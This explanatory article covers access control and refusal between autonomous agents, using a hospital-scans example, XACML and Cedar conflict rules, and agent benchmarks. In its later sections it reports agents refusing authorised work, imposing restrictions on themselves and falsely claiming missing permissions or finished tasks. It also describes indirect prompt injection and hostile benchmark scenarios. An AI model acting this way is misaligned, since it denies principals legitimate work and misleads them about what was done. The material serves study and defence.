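# How autonomous agents check, negotiate and refuse each other's requests under their own access policies

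## Background: requests, local policies and refusals between agents

An agent is software that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, without asking them to approve every step. Most agents in 2025 and 2026 run on a large language model, which plans a step, carries it out with its tools, reads the result and plans the next one. When agents of different principals meet, one (the requester) usually asks for something the other (the responder) controls, such as a file, a booking, a payment or a piece of work. The responder answers according to its local policy, a set of rules made by its own side that the requester often cannot read.

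Suppose a research institute's agent asks a hospital's agent for 5,000 medical scans, one per patient, and wants to keep them for 24 months. The institute is the requester's principal and the hospital is the responder's. The scope of the request covers which scans the institute would receive, what it could use them for, and how long it could keep them. Under the hospital's local policy, only accredited researchers may receive scans, nobody may keep them for more than 12 months, and a scan may leave the hospital only if the patient consented. Of the 5,000 patients, 4,200 had consented.

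Even a fully accredited institute can get at most 4,200 scans for 12 months, which is less than its agent requested. The institute can prove its accreditation by sending a credential, a digitally signed statement from whoever accredited it. It can accept the 12-month limit or withdraw its request. But the 800 missing consents have to come from people outside the conversation, so neither agent can supply them.

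### Why no administrator decides for both sides

Inside one company, a single administrator can write the rules for every agent and change them at will, but can't do this for other companies' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. One organisation may run all the agents. Several organisations may share a platform or an agreement, with common rules that bind everyone, but each organisation governs only its own agents. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, where no common authority exists and agents distrust strangers by default. The hospital and the institute share some governance if they have signed a data-sharing agreement, and very little if they have not.

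Some organisations will end up dealing with outside agents without having planned to. Reid and his co-authors warn that when a customer sends an agent to a service built for humans, a system that looked internal now contains a part that someone else governs.

A neutral third party deciding for both sides would need the facts on which each side bases its decision, and those are often the facts that each side most wants to hide. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for different owners, includes a bargaining task in which the buyer's budget and the seller's internal sales figures must stay with their owners. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from manufacturing, in which a supplier can attest that it is able to deliver at least 90 units without revealing its stock, its costs or its other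 customers' orders.

In the scheme that Wang and colleagues propose, a shared platform may coordinate the work, but each enterprise decides what it discloses, which actions it permits and what it consents to. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) also leaves control with each organisation in its design for buyers and sellers. Each organisation runs its own policy gateway next to its own records, and the gateway checks the organisation's current authority at the point where a transaction takes effect. However, an organisation that controls its own gateway can still sign false statements or fail to deliver.

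### How a responder checks a request

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which resource. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) summarises a common method, in which permissions attach to roles and users receive roles. A hospital radiologist, for example, may open a scan because the radiologist role permits it. This method suits the hospital's own staff but is of little use for an outside institute's agent, which is not on the staff list.

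For outsiders it makes more sense to decide on attributes, meaning facts about the requester, the resource and the request: accredited or not, consent on file or not, 24 months or 12. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that do not yet trust each other, has the responder's policy evaluate the attributes in the requester's credential. The result is a yes or no together with a set of capabilities, S_policy. The infrastructure sets a limit of its own, S_infra, and the session receives only what lies in both:

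S_session = S_policy ∩ S_infra

This form is useful because its output is a scope. A policy check that returns a set can pick out the 4,200 scans, while a yes-or-no check would have to reject the institute's whole request.

Two components usually handle each request. The enforcement point intercepts it before it reaches the resource, and the decision point applies the policy. In *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, the enforcement point forwards the request's authenticated attributes to the decision point, which fetches the current policy and the records of who delegated which part of their authority to whom. An agent may not supply its own policy or security status, because the institute's agent could then declare itself accredited.

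Access checks don't help if some requests can bypass them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) restates two old security principles: every request that crosses the boundary must be checked, and each component should hold only the permissions its task needs. It also warns that an administrator can mistakenly write a policy that allows too much, which even a perfect enforcement point would then apply.

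Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested whether the language model itself should check requests, using simulated organisations and five agent models. When an outsider without credentials sent a request and the model's own inclination to refuse was the only defence, the attack failed just 20% of the time. It failed every time once ordinary program code at the point of entry required requests to be signed. The whole simulation ran in one process with no network, so the results support the logic of the check but give little evidence of how well it would work in a live deployment.

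### From the Contract Net to language-model agents

The idea that machines could negotiate over work, and refuse it, predates the web. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a network of processors that shared out tasks among themselves, for example to build a map of vehicle traffic from scattered sensors. A node that wants to hand off a task, called the manager, announces the task and the conditions a bidder must meet. Idle nodes bid, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder or bidders it finds most suitable. Smith listed four features of negotiation: it is local, with no central control; information flows both ways; each party evaluates that information from its own point of view; and each party must choose the other. A manager that already knows which node it needs can skip the bidding and send the contract directly. The node may refuse the contract, and the refusal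 message has a slot for the justification.

This resembles the hospital's situation, but differs greatly because Smith's nodes were parts of one problem solver. A node was typically ineligible because it lacked a sensor, not a permission, and the manager wrote the eligibility conditions. In the hospital's case, the party that holds the resource writes them. Agent communication languages of the following decades included lack of permission as a ground for refusal. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards association of companies and universities, defined a "refuse" act in its *Communicative Act Library* (FIPA (2002)) and listed the requester's insufficient privilege as one of the grounds. From about 2000, researchers on automated trust negotiation studied parties with no history together, who show each other credentials step by step until each has seen enough.

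Language-model agents have raised the question again, and much of their communication uses two new protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, connects agents to each other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in such systems, describes the usual sequence. Agents publish or look up descriptions of what they can do, then one calls another with parameters and context, and that agent may call others in turn. This sequence lacks a basis for trust. According to Nguyen and Husain, popular agent frameworks do not give an agent an identity that another organisation can verify.

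Deployment lags behind the protocols. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare, even inside a single organisation. Much of the evidence on agents refusing each other therefore comes from simulations and prototypes.

### Five answers to one request

A request to the hospital's agent can have five outcomes. The agent can permit the request as made, refuse it, make a counteroffer by declining the original terms and proposing others, or report that the decision is pending. The request can also fail for technical reasons, which differs from a refusal because the agent has not decided against it.

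| Answer | What it could look like in the example | What the institute's agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The accredited institute asks for the 4,200 scans for 12 months; the hospital agrees | Collect the scans and stay within the scope |
| Refusal | The institute has shown no accreditation | Supply the credential and ask again, or stop |
| Counteroffer | "Not 5,000 for 24 months, but 4,200 for 12" | Accept, decline or propose something else |
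| Pending | A hospital official still has to approve the transfer | Wait or ask for a date, and treat nothing as agreed |
| Technical failure | The scan archive does not respond | Try again, if the permission still covers the new attempt |

The hospital can later withdraw a permit (revocation). A counteroffer permits nothing yet. Wang and colleagues give the example of a carrier offering faster delivery if the buyer pays the extra freight. The offer binds nobody until the required parties have confirmed the exact terms and the agreement takes effect. A counteroffer can be hard to tell from a conditional permit. In the FIPA library, an agent may agree to deliver a box and add that the job has low priority, which is a qualified yes. In practice, an answer is a counteroffer if the requester has to say yes again before anything happens.

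Agent protocols have long distinguished refusal from technical failure. Smith already distinguished a refusal to execute a contract from a notice that the message had arrived garbled. In the *Request Interaction Protocol*, a companion standard from FIPA (2002), the responder first refuses or agrees, and only after agreeing can it report a failure or a result. The requester can conclude from a failure that the action was possible, at least when the responder tried it, whereas a refusal means that the responder considers the action impossible. The responder uses a third act, "not-understood", when it could not interpret the message, and the sender can then assume that nothing has happened as a result.

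The older FIPA vocabulary has gaps. Its "refuse" act covers both an agent that lacks the information and one that isn't allowed to share it, and only the reason field distinguishes them. That field may give no actual reason, and even when it does, the recipient isn't guaranteed to be able to interpret it. The library's 22 acts also don't include one for saying that a decision is still pending. Wang and colleagues' scheme lets a participant report this, and it doesn't treat silence, a missed deadline or a coordinator's announcement that the talks are over as agreement.

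### What goes wrong when an agent confuses them

A requester's next step depends on why its request failed. Smith considered a task announcement that drew no bids. The nodes might be busy, unable to do the job, or rank other tasks higher. He therefore let the manager require an immediate reply of BUSY, INELIGIBLE or LOW RANKING. If every node is busy, the manager waits and can then repeat the announcement. Repeating it is pointless if every node is ineligible, but the manager may loosen its conditions. Because these replies add message traffic, the manager asks for them only after ordinary announcements have failed.

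In the hospital case, an agent that mistook the counteroffer for a flat refusal would give up 4,200 scans that its principal could have had, while one that mistook it for a permit on the original terms would keep the scans a year too long. Reading "pending" as "yes" causes similar problems. Wang and colleagues point out that if a road closure delays a shipment and the carrier treats its proposed new date as settled, the buyer may still be counting on the old one.

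Language-model agents sometimes misread refusals. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six systems as personal assistants handling insurance, housing and work matters in eight simulated worlds of 60 days each. One agent recorded a rejection in its notes as an instruction to wait for another record. Days later it was still waiting, although the rejection had set no such condition. The researchers sorted 1,936 failures by main cause and attributed 18.9% to restrictions that the agent had imposed on itself. This share ranged from 2.4% to 29.8% across systems. Misread refusals make up only part of this category, which includes every restriction without a basis in the task. The error seems reversible, because when the researchers corrected a note that wrongly forbade contact, the agents resumed the inquiries they were allowed to make and still respected the real bans.

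*NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions, and describes a case in which a technical error led to a refusal. A customer confirmed an airline booking, but the agent's first attempt failed because of a data format error, and the agent silently retried. The policy required the customer's confirmation immediately before each booking. The first attempt had already used up that confirmation, so the check blocked the second. The agent then reported that the policy gate had blocked the booking and passed the customer to a human colleague, with a summary that named the rule. Anyone reading that summary would look for a policy problem, although the trouble began with a badly formatted field. The block was still defensible, because an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the customer last approved, and a second attempt therefore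 needs new confirmation.

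## Checking a request against local rules and settling conflicts between them

Rules that make sense separately can produce opposite results for the same request. If an accredited institute asks the hospital for scans it would keep for 24 months, the accreditation rule counts in favour of the request but the retention rule counts against it. The hospital's decision point has to combine the two results into one before its agent can reply.

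XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard from the consortium OASIS, specifies in detail how to check a request against local rules and settle conflicts between them. Version 3.0 dates from 2013 and uses the XML text format. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the same four decisions and the main ways of combining rules, but prescribes no file format. Hospitals may well encounter these ideas, since HL7, a standards body for health data, borrows them from XACML in its trial-use code list *Permission Rule Combining*.

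### From attributes to one of four decisions

An evaluation starts when the enforcement point sends the decision point the attributes it has for the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, such as the time. The decision point can request more, which a helper component fetches, for instance from a register of accredited researchers. Once the decision point has tested an attribute, it must use the same value until the evaluation ends, so an accreditation that lapses halfway through can't count as valid under one rule and expired under another.

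The decision point then evaluates the rules. Every XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny, and usually a target and a condition that limit when it applies. Leaving consent aside for now, the hospital has two rules. The accreditation rule returns Permit if the requester is an accredited researcher, and the retention rule returns Deny if the requested retention period exceeds 12 months.

A rule returns its effect, Permit or Deny, if it applies to the request, and NotApplicable if it doesn't. An unaccredited requester therefore gets neither a Permit nor a Deny from the accreditation rule. If an error or a missing value prevents the test, the rule returns Indeterminate, and the decision point records which effect the rule could have had.

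A combining algorithm merges these results, and the decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no rule covered the request. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not decide, for example because an attribute was missing, the policy contained a syntax error or a calculation divided by zero.

The enforcement point then acts on the decision. OASIS describes a deny-biased one, which grants access only on a Permit, and a permit-biased one, which refuses access only on a Deny. It strongly advises against treating NotApplicable as a Permit where requests come from many different applications. A web address, for example, has several equivalent spellings, and the rule meant to cover it may not match an unusual one. An agent that serves strangers faces this risk, so it needs a deny-biased enforcement point.

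This safeguard makes refusals harder to act on, because the institute's agent gets the same refusal whether the hospital forbids the transfer, has no rule about it or could not reach its register, and each case calls for a different next step. However, the standard lets the enforcement point add information and resubmit the request before refusing.

A Permit can also carry obligations, which are actions that the enforcement point must perform along with the decision. If the enforcement point doesn't understand an obligation or can't fulfil it, it must not give access. The hospital could use an obligation to make its own system log every transfer, but not to make the institute delete the scans after 12 months, because the hospital's enforcement point doesn't control the institute's computers.

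### How the combining algorithm changes the answer

Deny-overrides returns Deny if any rule does. It returns Permit only if some rule returns Permit, none returns Deny, and no rule that could have returned Deny produces an error. Permit-overrides works the same way with Permit and Deny swapped. First-applicable checks the rules in their listed order and stops at the first one that returns a Permit, a Deny or an error.

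The table shows the three algorithms applied to the hospital's two rules, assuming the policy marks both attributes as required and lists the accreditation rule first.

| Request | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited, 12 months | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Accredited, 24 months | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| Not accredited, 12 months | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
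| Not accredited, 24 months | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Accreditation missing, 12 months | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Accreditation missing, 24 months | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Accredited, period missing | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |

With the same two rules, the accredited institute that wants to keep scans for 24 months gets them under two of the algorithms but not under deny-overrides. If the hospital moved the retention rule to the top of the list, first-applicable would produce the same decisions as deny-overrides in all seven rows.

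Under deny-overrides, a ban always overrides a permission. This protects whoever wrote the ban, but requesters lose access even when the ban is a mistake. Under permit-overrides, a permission always overrides a ban, so here the patients whom the 12-month limit was meant to protect lose that protection. First-applicable leaves the outcome to whoever orders the list, which is workable with two rules but risky with several hundred that different departments maintain.

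None of the three algorithms returns Deny for the unaccredited institute that wants 12 months, because neither rule applies to its request. A deny-biased enforcement point would refuse the request anyway, but OASIS recommends a policy that returns Deny when no rule applies. The hospital can't simply add a rule that denies every request, because under deny-overrides that rule would also block accredited researchers.

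XACML has another algorithm for this purpose, deny-unless-permit, which is less strict than its name suggests. It returns Permit if any rule or policy does, and Deny in every other case. It works well as an outer layer around a policy that already uses deny-overrides. Applied directly to the hospital's two rules, it would give the accredited institute its 24 months, because one Permit outweighs any Deny.

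### When an attribute is missing

If the institute's agent has not sent its accreditation, the result depends on a setting called MustBePresent, which applies to each reference to an attribute in an XACML policy. The setting is off by default, so the missing value is treated as an empty collection. Nothing in the collection matches, and the accreditation rule returns NotApplicable, as if the institute had no accreditation.

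With the setting on, the rule returns Indeterminate, as in the table. The decision point can then name the missing attribute, and the enforcement point can add it and resend the request. The decision point is not allowed to request an attribute that the request already contained, so the retries must eventually end. Supplying the missing value may still not be enough for a decision. The decision point may also withhold the attribute's name, since knowing which attributes a policy checks could help an intruder.

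The combining algorithm also affects whether the institute has a reason to disclose its accreditation. If the institute asks for 24 months and has sent no accreditation, deny-overrides returns Deny at once, because no credential could change that result. This saves the institute from disclosing a credential for nothing, but if it comes back asking for 12 months, it may learn only then that it needs one. Permit-overrides instead returns Indeterminate, which gives the institute a reason to send its credential.

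A missing retention period is more dangerous, because the requester gains by leaving it out. If MustBePresent is off and the hospital wrote its limit as a simple match, the retention rule returns NotApplicable. The accreditation rule returns Permit, so under all three algorithms the institute gets the scans with no time limit. Turning MustBePresent on prevents this under deny-overrides, but not under permit-overrides or when the accreditation rule is listed first (see the last row of the table).

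OASIS warns about rules of this type, which take away access that another rule gives. One of its examples is a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk, which lets a bad risk in if the credit record is unavailable. In another, a company lets everyone in its engineering department change source code, except secretaries. The department then merges with one that calls its secretaries administrative assistants, and those assistants can now change the code. Different organisations are likely to use different labels, so it is safer for the hospital to list the accreditations it accepts than those it rejects.

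### Cedar's fixed rule

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), doesn't offer a choice of algorithm for settling conflicts. Each policy either permits or forbids. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) define the outcome using two sets: P, the permit policies that the request satisfies, and F, the forbid policies it satisfies.

Allow if F = ∅ and P ≠ ∅; otherwise Deny

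Cedar denies the accredited institute's request for 24 months regardless of policy order. It also denies the unaccredited institute's request for 12 months, because no policy permits it. Cedar's diagnostics list the forbid policies that caused a Deny, and the list is empty if the request only lacked a permit. The hospital's staff can therefore tell whether a policy forbade the request or none permitted it, although what the requester should be told is a separate question.

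A fixed rule makes each policy easier to read because nobody can cancel a forbid by adding a permit elsewhere. A reader can understand the forbid without knowing the rest of the policy. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives the example of a photo-sharing service that forbids access to other people's private photos. If Jane accidentally shares a private photo of a receipt with Alice, the forbid blocks Alice. It would also block her if Jane had shared the photo on purpose, so the service's safety rule overrides the owner's wishes.

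Exceptions are harder to make. If the hospital wanted to let a long-running cancer study keep scans for five years, adding a new permit would have no effect. Someone would have to write the exception into the forbid, so only those who control the forbid can make exceptions to it.

Cutler and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to prove that a satisfied forbid always leads to a Deny and that no request is allowed without a satisfied permit. They found several bugs while working on the proofs. They also built a tool that compares two versions of a policy and, if the versions differ, produces a request that one allows and the other denies. A hospital that simplifies its rules could use the tool to check that nobody gains or loses access. Neither the proofs nor the tool checks the facts supplied to Cedar, so if the hospital's register wrongly lists an institute as accredited, Cedar will treat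 it as accredited.

Developers already use Cedar to control agents. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies it to the tools an agent calls. In *Cedar Authorization*, part of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, the user's identity becomes Cedar's principal, the tool's name becomes the action, and the tool's arguments become context that the policies can read. Ordinary program code, not the language model, makes the decision. But in such a design, the calling agent would fill in the retention period as an argument, or leave it out.

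When a Cedar policy tries to read a missing value, it produces an error and Cedar skips the policy. If the hospital's forbid reads a retention period that the request leaves out, Cedar skips the forbid, applies the permit for accredited researchers and allows the transfer. The blog One Cloud Please describes the same problem with a forbid meant to block calls from outside an administrators' network. The policy expected the network value to be "false" for outside calls, but the application omitted the value, so Cedar let the calls through.

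The Cedar documentation explains why an error in a policy doesn't automatically deny a request. If it did, an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing every request because the 101st had a mistake in it. An application can also read the reported errors and decide differently. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, the manual for a commercial platform that runs agents, a forbid policy that fails with an error does deny the request. A carelessly written ban on reading confidential agents' settings would therefore block access to every agent without a confidentiality tag. Redpanda's approach seems better for medical scans, because policy errors inconvenience legitimate users, whereas under Cedar's approach they put the owner of the data at risk.

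Both systems can check policies in advance and reject those that read an optional value without first testing that it exists. That prevents the error but not necessarily the leak. Here are two ways to write the condition on the hospital's forbid:

`when { context has months && context.months > 12 }`

`unless { context has months && context.months <= 12 }`

Both versions pass the check. Under the "when" version, the ban doesn't cover a request that states no period, so the accredited institute gets the scans indefinitely. The "unless" version bans every request that doesn't state a period of 12 months or less. Redpanda recommends the "unless" pattern for material that should stay closed until someone has explicitly cleared it.

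A service that uses Cedar's language doesn't necessarily follow Cedar's rule that a forbid overrides a permit. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service in which a configured priority determines whether a forbid wins, so an outsider who knows only that a responder uses Cedar can't be sure how it settles conflicts.

### Conflicts between permissions, bans and duties

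A clash between a permit and a ban is only one type of policy conflict. Moffett and Sloman (1993), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, studied policy conflicts when computers began to take over routine management tasks. Lupu and Sloman's *Conflict analysis for management policies* describes three cases: one policy may permit what another forbids, one may oblige a manager to do what another forbids, or two permissions may be harmless separately but not together, as when the same manager may both sign cheques and approve the payments.

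Combining algorithms handle only conflicts between a permit and a ban. In such a conflict, the hospital can always obey its rules by doing nothing, so refusal is a natural default. But when the hospital has a duty to act, refusing can itself break a rule. Suppose it has signed a contract to deliver scans to the institute within 30 days, while its own policy forbids the transfer. It must then break either the contract or the policy. Deny-overrides would refuse the transfer without weighing the consequences of either breach.

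In the cheque example, both requests return Permit, so an algorithm has no Deny to act on. The problem appears only when someone compares the two permissions or checks what the manager has already done. The same problem arises when a hospital official may both request and approve exceptions to the 12-month limit.

Policy designers have proposed other ways to rank rules. One is to give each policy a priority number. This allows any ranking, but administrators who assign numbers independently can easily produce an inconsistent system. Another is to let the more specific rule take precedence. This makes exceptions easy, since a narrow permit for the cancer study would override the general ban, but it also lets any department that can write narrow permits exempt itself from a hospital-wide ban.

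Research on multi-agent systems offers an alternative to picking a winner. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, treat permissions, prohibitions and obligations as formulas with variables and limits on their values. Their method looks for values to which two conflicting norms both apply, and then narrows one of the norms until the overlap disappears. Let t be the retention period in months:

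Permission: accredited researchers may keep scans for any t > 0

Prohibition: nobody may keep scans for t > 12

Both norms apply when an accredited researcher requests t > 12. Narrowing the permission to 0 < t ≤ 12 removes the conflict. The request for 24 months still fails, but unlike a bare Deny, the narrowed permission shows what the institute could have, so the hospital's agent can make a counteroffer.

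The hospital could instead narrow the prohibition so that it no longer covers accredited researchers. The mathematics can be used to find the overlap, but not to decide which norm should give way. To decide that, the three researchers formalise old legal principles, such as that the higher authority or the later rule prevails. The method guarantees consistent norms, but the lower-ranked norm then covers less than its author intended.

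### When an item has several owners

In the examples so far, one organisation has written all the rules, but more than one party often has a say over personal data. In an example from OASIS, a person sets some of the conditions for disclosing their data and the company that holds the data sets others, so a decision needs both sets. Whoever chooses the combining algorithm can decide in advance whose rules prevail in a dispute. If the hospital chose permit-overrides, for example, its own permit would override any patient's objection.

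Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, studied conflicts over who may see photos that show several people. Social networks usually let the person who uploads a photo decide who sees it. Such and Criado proposed a software mediator that compares everyone's preferences, holds the photo back if those preferences conflict, and suggests a solution for each disputed viewer. If everyone accepts, the solution takes effect. Otherwise, the people in the photo have to settle the conflict themselves.

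The mediator estimates how willing each person is to give way. It uses a scale of closeness between friends from 0 to δ, where δ is 5 in their example. The sensitivity S of a photo is high if the person shares it only with close friends. The importance I of a disputed viewer is the gap between how close that viewer is and how close a friend normally has to be to see the photo. Willingness W runs from 0 to 1:

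W = ½ × ( |δ − I| / (δ + I) + |δ − S| / (δ + S) )

In the worked example, Alice and Bob appear in a photo together. Bob would share it with Charlie, Dan, Eve and Frank, but Alice would share it only with Charlie and Dan. For Alice, S is 2 and the importance of Eve, a distant acquaintance, is 1. Her willingness to let Eve see the photo is therefore ½ × (4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55. Her willingness to let Frank, whom she doesn't know, see it is 0.43.

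Anything above 0.5 counts as high. If everyone's willingness is high, the majority decides, and the uploader breaks a tie. If two people with low willingness want opposite things, the viewer gets no access. In all other cases, those with high willingness give way. Eve is Bob's best friend and his willingness to exclude her is low, so Alice gives way and Eve sees the photo. Bob cares little about Frank, so Frank does not. (By the paper's own definitions, Bob's values come to 0.38 for Eve and 0.67 for Frank. Its table gives 0.34 and 0.71, which leads to the same result.)

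To test the mediator, Such and Criado recruited 50 people and showed each ten photos. For each photo, participants imagined being a particular person in it and chose who should see it. The software then told them that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer, and asked whether they would give way. The researchers compared the participants' answers in these 500 scenarios with the mediator's predictions and with three simpler rules.

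The mediator matched people's choices most often, followed by a veto (where one objection is enough to block a viewer), then majority voting, then letting the uploader decide. The mediator's rules predicted that the participant would give way in 283 scenarios and hold firm in 217. Age, gender and concern about privacy did not significantly affect how well the rules fitted.

These results support the idea that people's concessions depend on the situation, at least among friends. They are weaker evidence about real disputes, because participants imagined themselves in strangers' photos and never faced the other side. A mediator can also match what people would concede and still fail to protect them. Alice had explicitly excluded Eve, and the mediator proposed to overrule her based on a formula's estimate that she wouldn't mind much. She can still reject the proposal, but Such and Criado also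 suggest letting users accept all proposals automatically, which would remove that protection.

The simpler rules can also be unfair. If the uploader decides, everyone else in the photo has no say. Under majority voting, the group can share a photo that embarrasses one person in it. A veto protects that person, but it also lets someone with a trivial objection block a harmless holiday picture. Other researchers have proposed auctions in which people bid for their preferred setting with credits they earn by sharing. Such and Criado object that bidding is hard to understand and that anyone with enough credits could dictate the outcome.

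The mediator has a further weakness when used between organisations, because it assumes that stated preferences are sincere. Suppose Alice pretended that she wanted to share the photo only with Charlie. The formula would then rate the photo as more sensitive, and her willingness to admit Eve would fall from 0.55 to about 0.18. Two people with low willingness would then disagree about Eve, so Eve would be denied access. Dan would lose access too, but Alice may be happy to accept that. Friends may rarely use such tactics, but a company's agent that negotiates every day has good reason to learn them.

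The hospital's consent rule blocks the release of any scan whose patient has not consented. XACML and Cedar return one decision per request, so if the hospital's agent asks about all the scans at once, a single missing consent blocks them all. To release the 4,200 scans that have consent, the agent has to make a separate request for each one.

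## How reliably language-model agents apply access rules

A decision point that runs XACML or Cedar always gives the same answer given the same request and facts. Many agents have no such component. Their developers instead write the rules into the prompt, the text the language model reads before it acts, and rely on the model to follow them.

The hospital could tell its agent in the prompt that nobody may keep scans for more than 12 months, and let the model decide whether to call the tool that transfers them. Or it could put a program called a gate between the model and the tool, to serve as the decision and enforcement points.

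A model can interpret a request that nobody foresaw, but it can also misread a rule or obey an instruction hidden in a document (indirect prompt injection). No argument can make a gate skip a rule. However, a gate also enforces badly written rules, and it can only check the calls that the model makes. If the model wrongly refuses an accredited institute, it makes no call, so the gate cannot catch the mistake. Research that 4,200 patients consented to is then delayed.

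Models often have to apply access rules without the facts they need. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited four runtimes, the programs that connect a model to chat channels and tools. All four belong to the family of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. None gave the model a stable identifier for the sender of a message or a list of what the sender may do. Once a message had been let through, the model could not tell the user's instructions from those in a document it had opened. OpenClaw's developers chose this design for an assistant with one trusted owner, but it is poorly suited to an agent that answers outsiders.

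### The same request with and without permission

SudoBench is a benchmark of 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair have the same user prompt, document, tool and target file, but differ in one fact that determines whether the request is authorised. A model passes a pair only if it carries out the authorised request and not the unauthorised one, so a model that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

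The pairs fall into three groups of 45. In the first, a user asks for something that only some staff may have. In the second, the agent opens a document containing a request, written either by a colleague whose identity the runtime has confirmed or by an outsider whose identity it has not. In the third, the request's author is always a verified colleague, but the session's list of permissions covers the action in only one half of each pair.

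Siu and colleagues ran ten models in April and May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and varied how much each model could see. The table gives averages over all ten.

| What the model received | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests refused | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither authors nor permissions | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| A label with each document's author and whether the runtime had verified them | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% |
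| A list of the session's permissions | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% |
| Both | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| Both, plus a program that blocks every unauthorised call | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

In the first row, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so it can pass only by chance. Extra information made the models much better at refusing unauthorised requests but hardly changed how many authorised ones they completed. The last row is calculated from the previous row's records and is an upper bound, because in the group with outside authors a real gate would have to trace which document had prompted each call.

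The averages don't show that some models erred in opposite directions. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 refused practically every unauthorised request but completed only 33% of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both requests correctly in 64% of pairs. A hospital that tested only for leaks would rate GPT-5.4 highly and miss that it fails about two-thirds of legitimate requests.

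The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify, by cause, 500 cases in which models failed authorised requests. In 22%, the tested model refused because the material seemed sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning permissions. In another 12%, it made a false claim about authorisation, for example that a permission was missing when the session listed it. The rest had other causes, such as confusion about the task, or were unclear. Showing models the permissions made refusals over sensitivity rarer but misread permissions more common.

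Models were most likely to carry out neither request in a pair when the requests involved personnel, finance or client files, and least likely when the requests would send data outside the firm. The kind of file seems to have affected the models' behavior more than its destination did.

With full information, 15% of the failures on authorised requests were runs that hit the five-turn limit, rather than refusals. Without those runs, the completion rate would be 66.7%. The pattern recurred in a smaller set of 45 pairs in a fictional hospital. Given the relevant information, models got both halves right in 39% to 64% of pairs, depending on the group. In every condition, they did nothing in both halves of 35% to 42% of pairs.

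### Correct refusals on the wrong ground

A model can also refuse correctly for a bad reason. Siu and colleagues sampled 500 correct refusals from runs in which the model had received at least some information about authors or permissions, and again used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify them. The model cited the authorisation signal, such as an unverified author or a missing permission, in 359 refusals and gave an unrelated reason in 50. The other 91 were ambiguous.

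In most of the unrelated cases, the model falsely reported that it had finished the task instead of refusing it. It had never called the tool, so nothing unauthorised had happened, and the benchmark counted the response as correct. In practice, the person who asked would believe that the work was done.

A correct refusal for the wrong reason is weak evidence that an agent applies the rules. Suppose the hospital's agent refuses an unaccredited institute because medical scans are sensitive. It would probably also refuse an accredited institute asking for the same scans, and it might grant another unaccredited institute's request for something that sounded harmless. Even if the stated reason is right, it may not be why the agent refused. Scoring in pairs is a stronger test because it shows whether the answer changes when only the permission does.

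The audit probably understates how often models cited the right ground, because the judge saw at most the first 250 characters of each response. The researchers reran the group with varying permissions on nine models and kept the full text. When the models could see the permissions, between 87% and 92% of their correct refusals cited the authorisation signal. The figure of 50 is also rough, because a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with Opus on 89% of the 500 cases but on only 38% of those that Opus had called unrelated.

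### When each agent guards its own owner's data

SudoBench tests one firm's assistant, whereas the hospital and the institute each have their own agent and data. *WeClawArena* is closer to their situation. Each owner has a separate workspace with files, records, tools and policies, and each agent sees only its own workspace and the messages it receives. The agents have to finish a joint task without moving protected data between workspaces.

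The benchmark has 124 tasks in bargaining, bidding, travel, software, clinical work and trading. Each task has an ordinary version and four versions with hostile material, for 620 scenarios in total. The hostile material is designed to disrupt the joint work, corrupt tools or evidence, leak protected information, or get an agent to accept invalid authority, such as an approval from the wrong person.

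Task success depends mainly on the final state of the workspaces. A language model reads the record of the run and counts an attack as successful only if the intended harm occurred and the evidence links that harm to the attack. The two scores have to be separate because a buyer's agent can complete a valid purchase and still reveal its owner's budget.

Success rates for the eight models tested varied widely by domain. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 83% of travel scenarios, 63% of bargaining scenarios and 34% of software scenarios. In the clinical scenarios, where agents handle case records under approval and consent rules, no model got above 40%. These rates combine ordinary and hostile versions of the scenarios. They also don't measure over-refusal directly, since an agent can fail a task by withholding something it should have shared, running out of turns or being unable to do the work.

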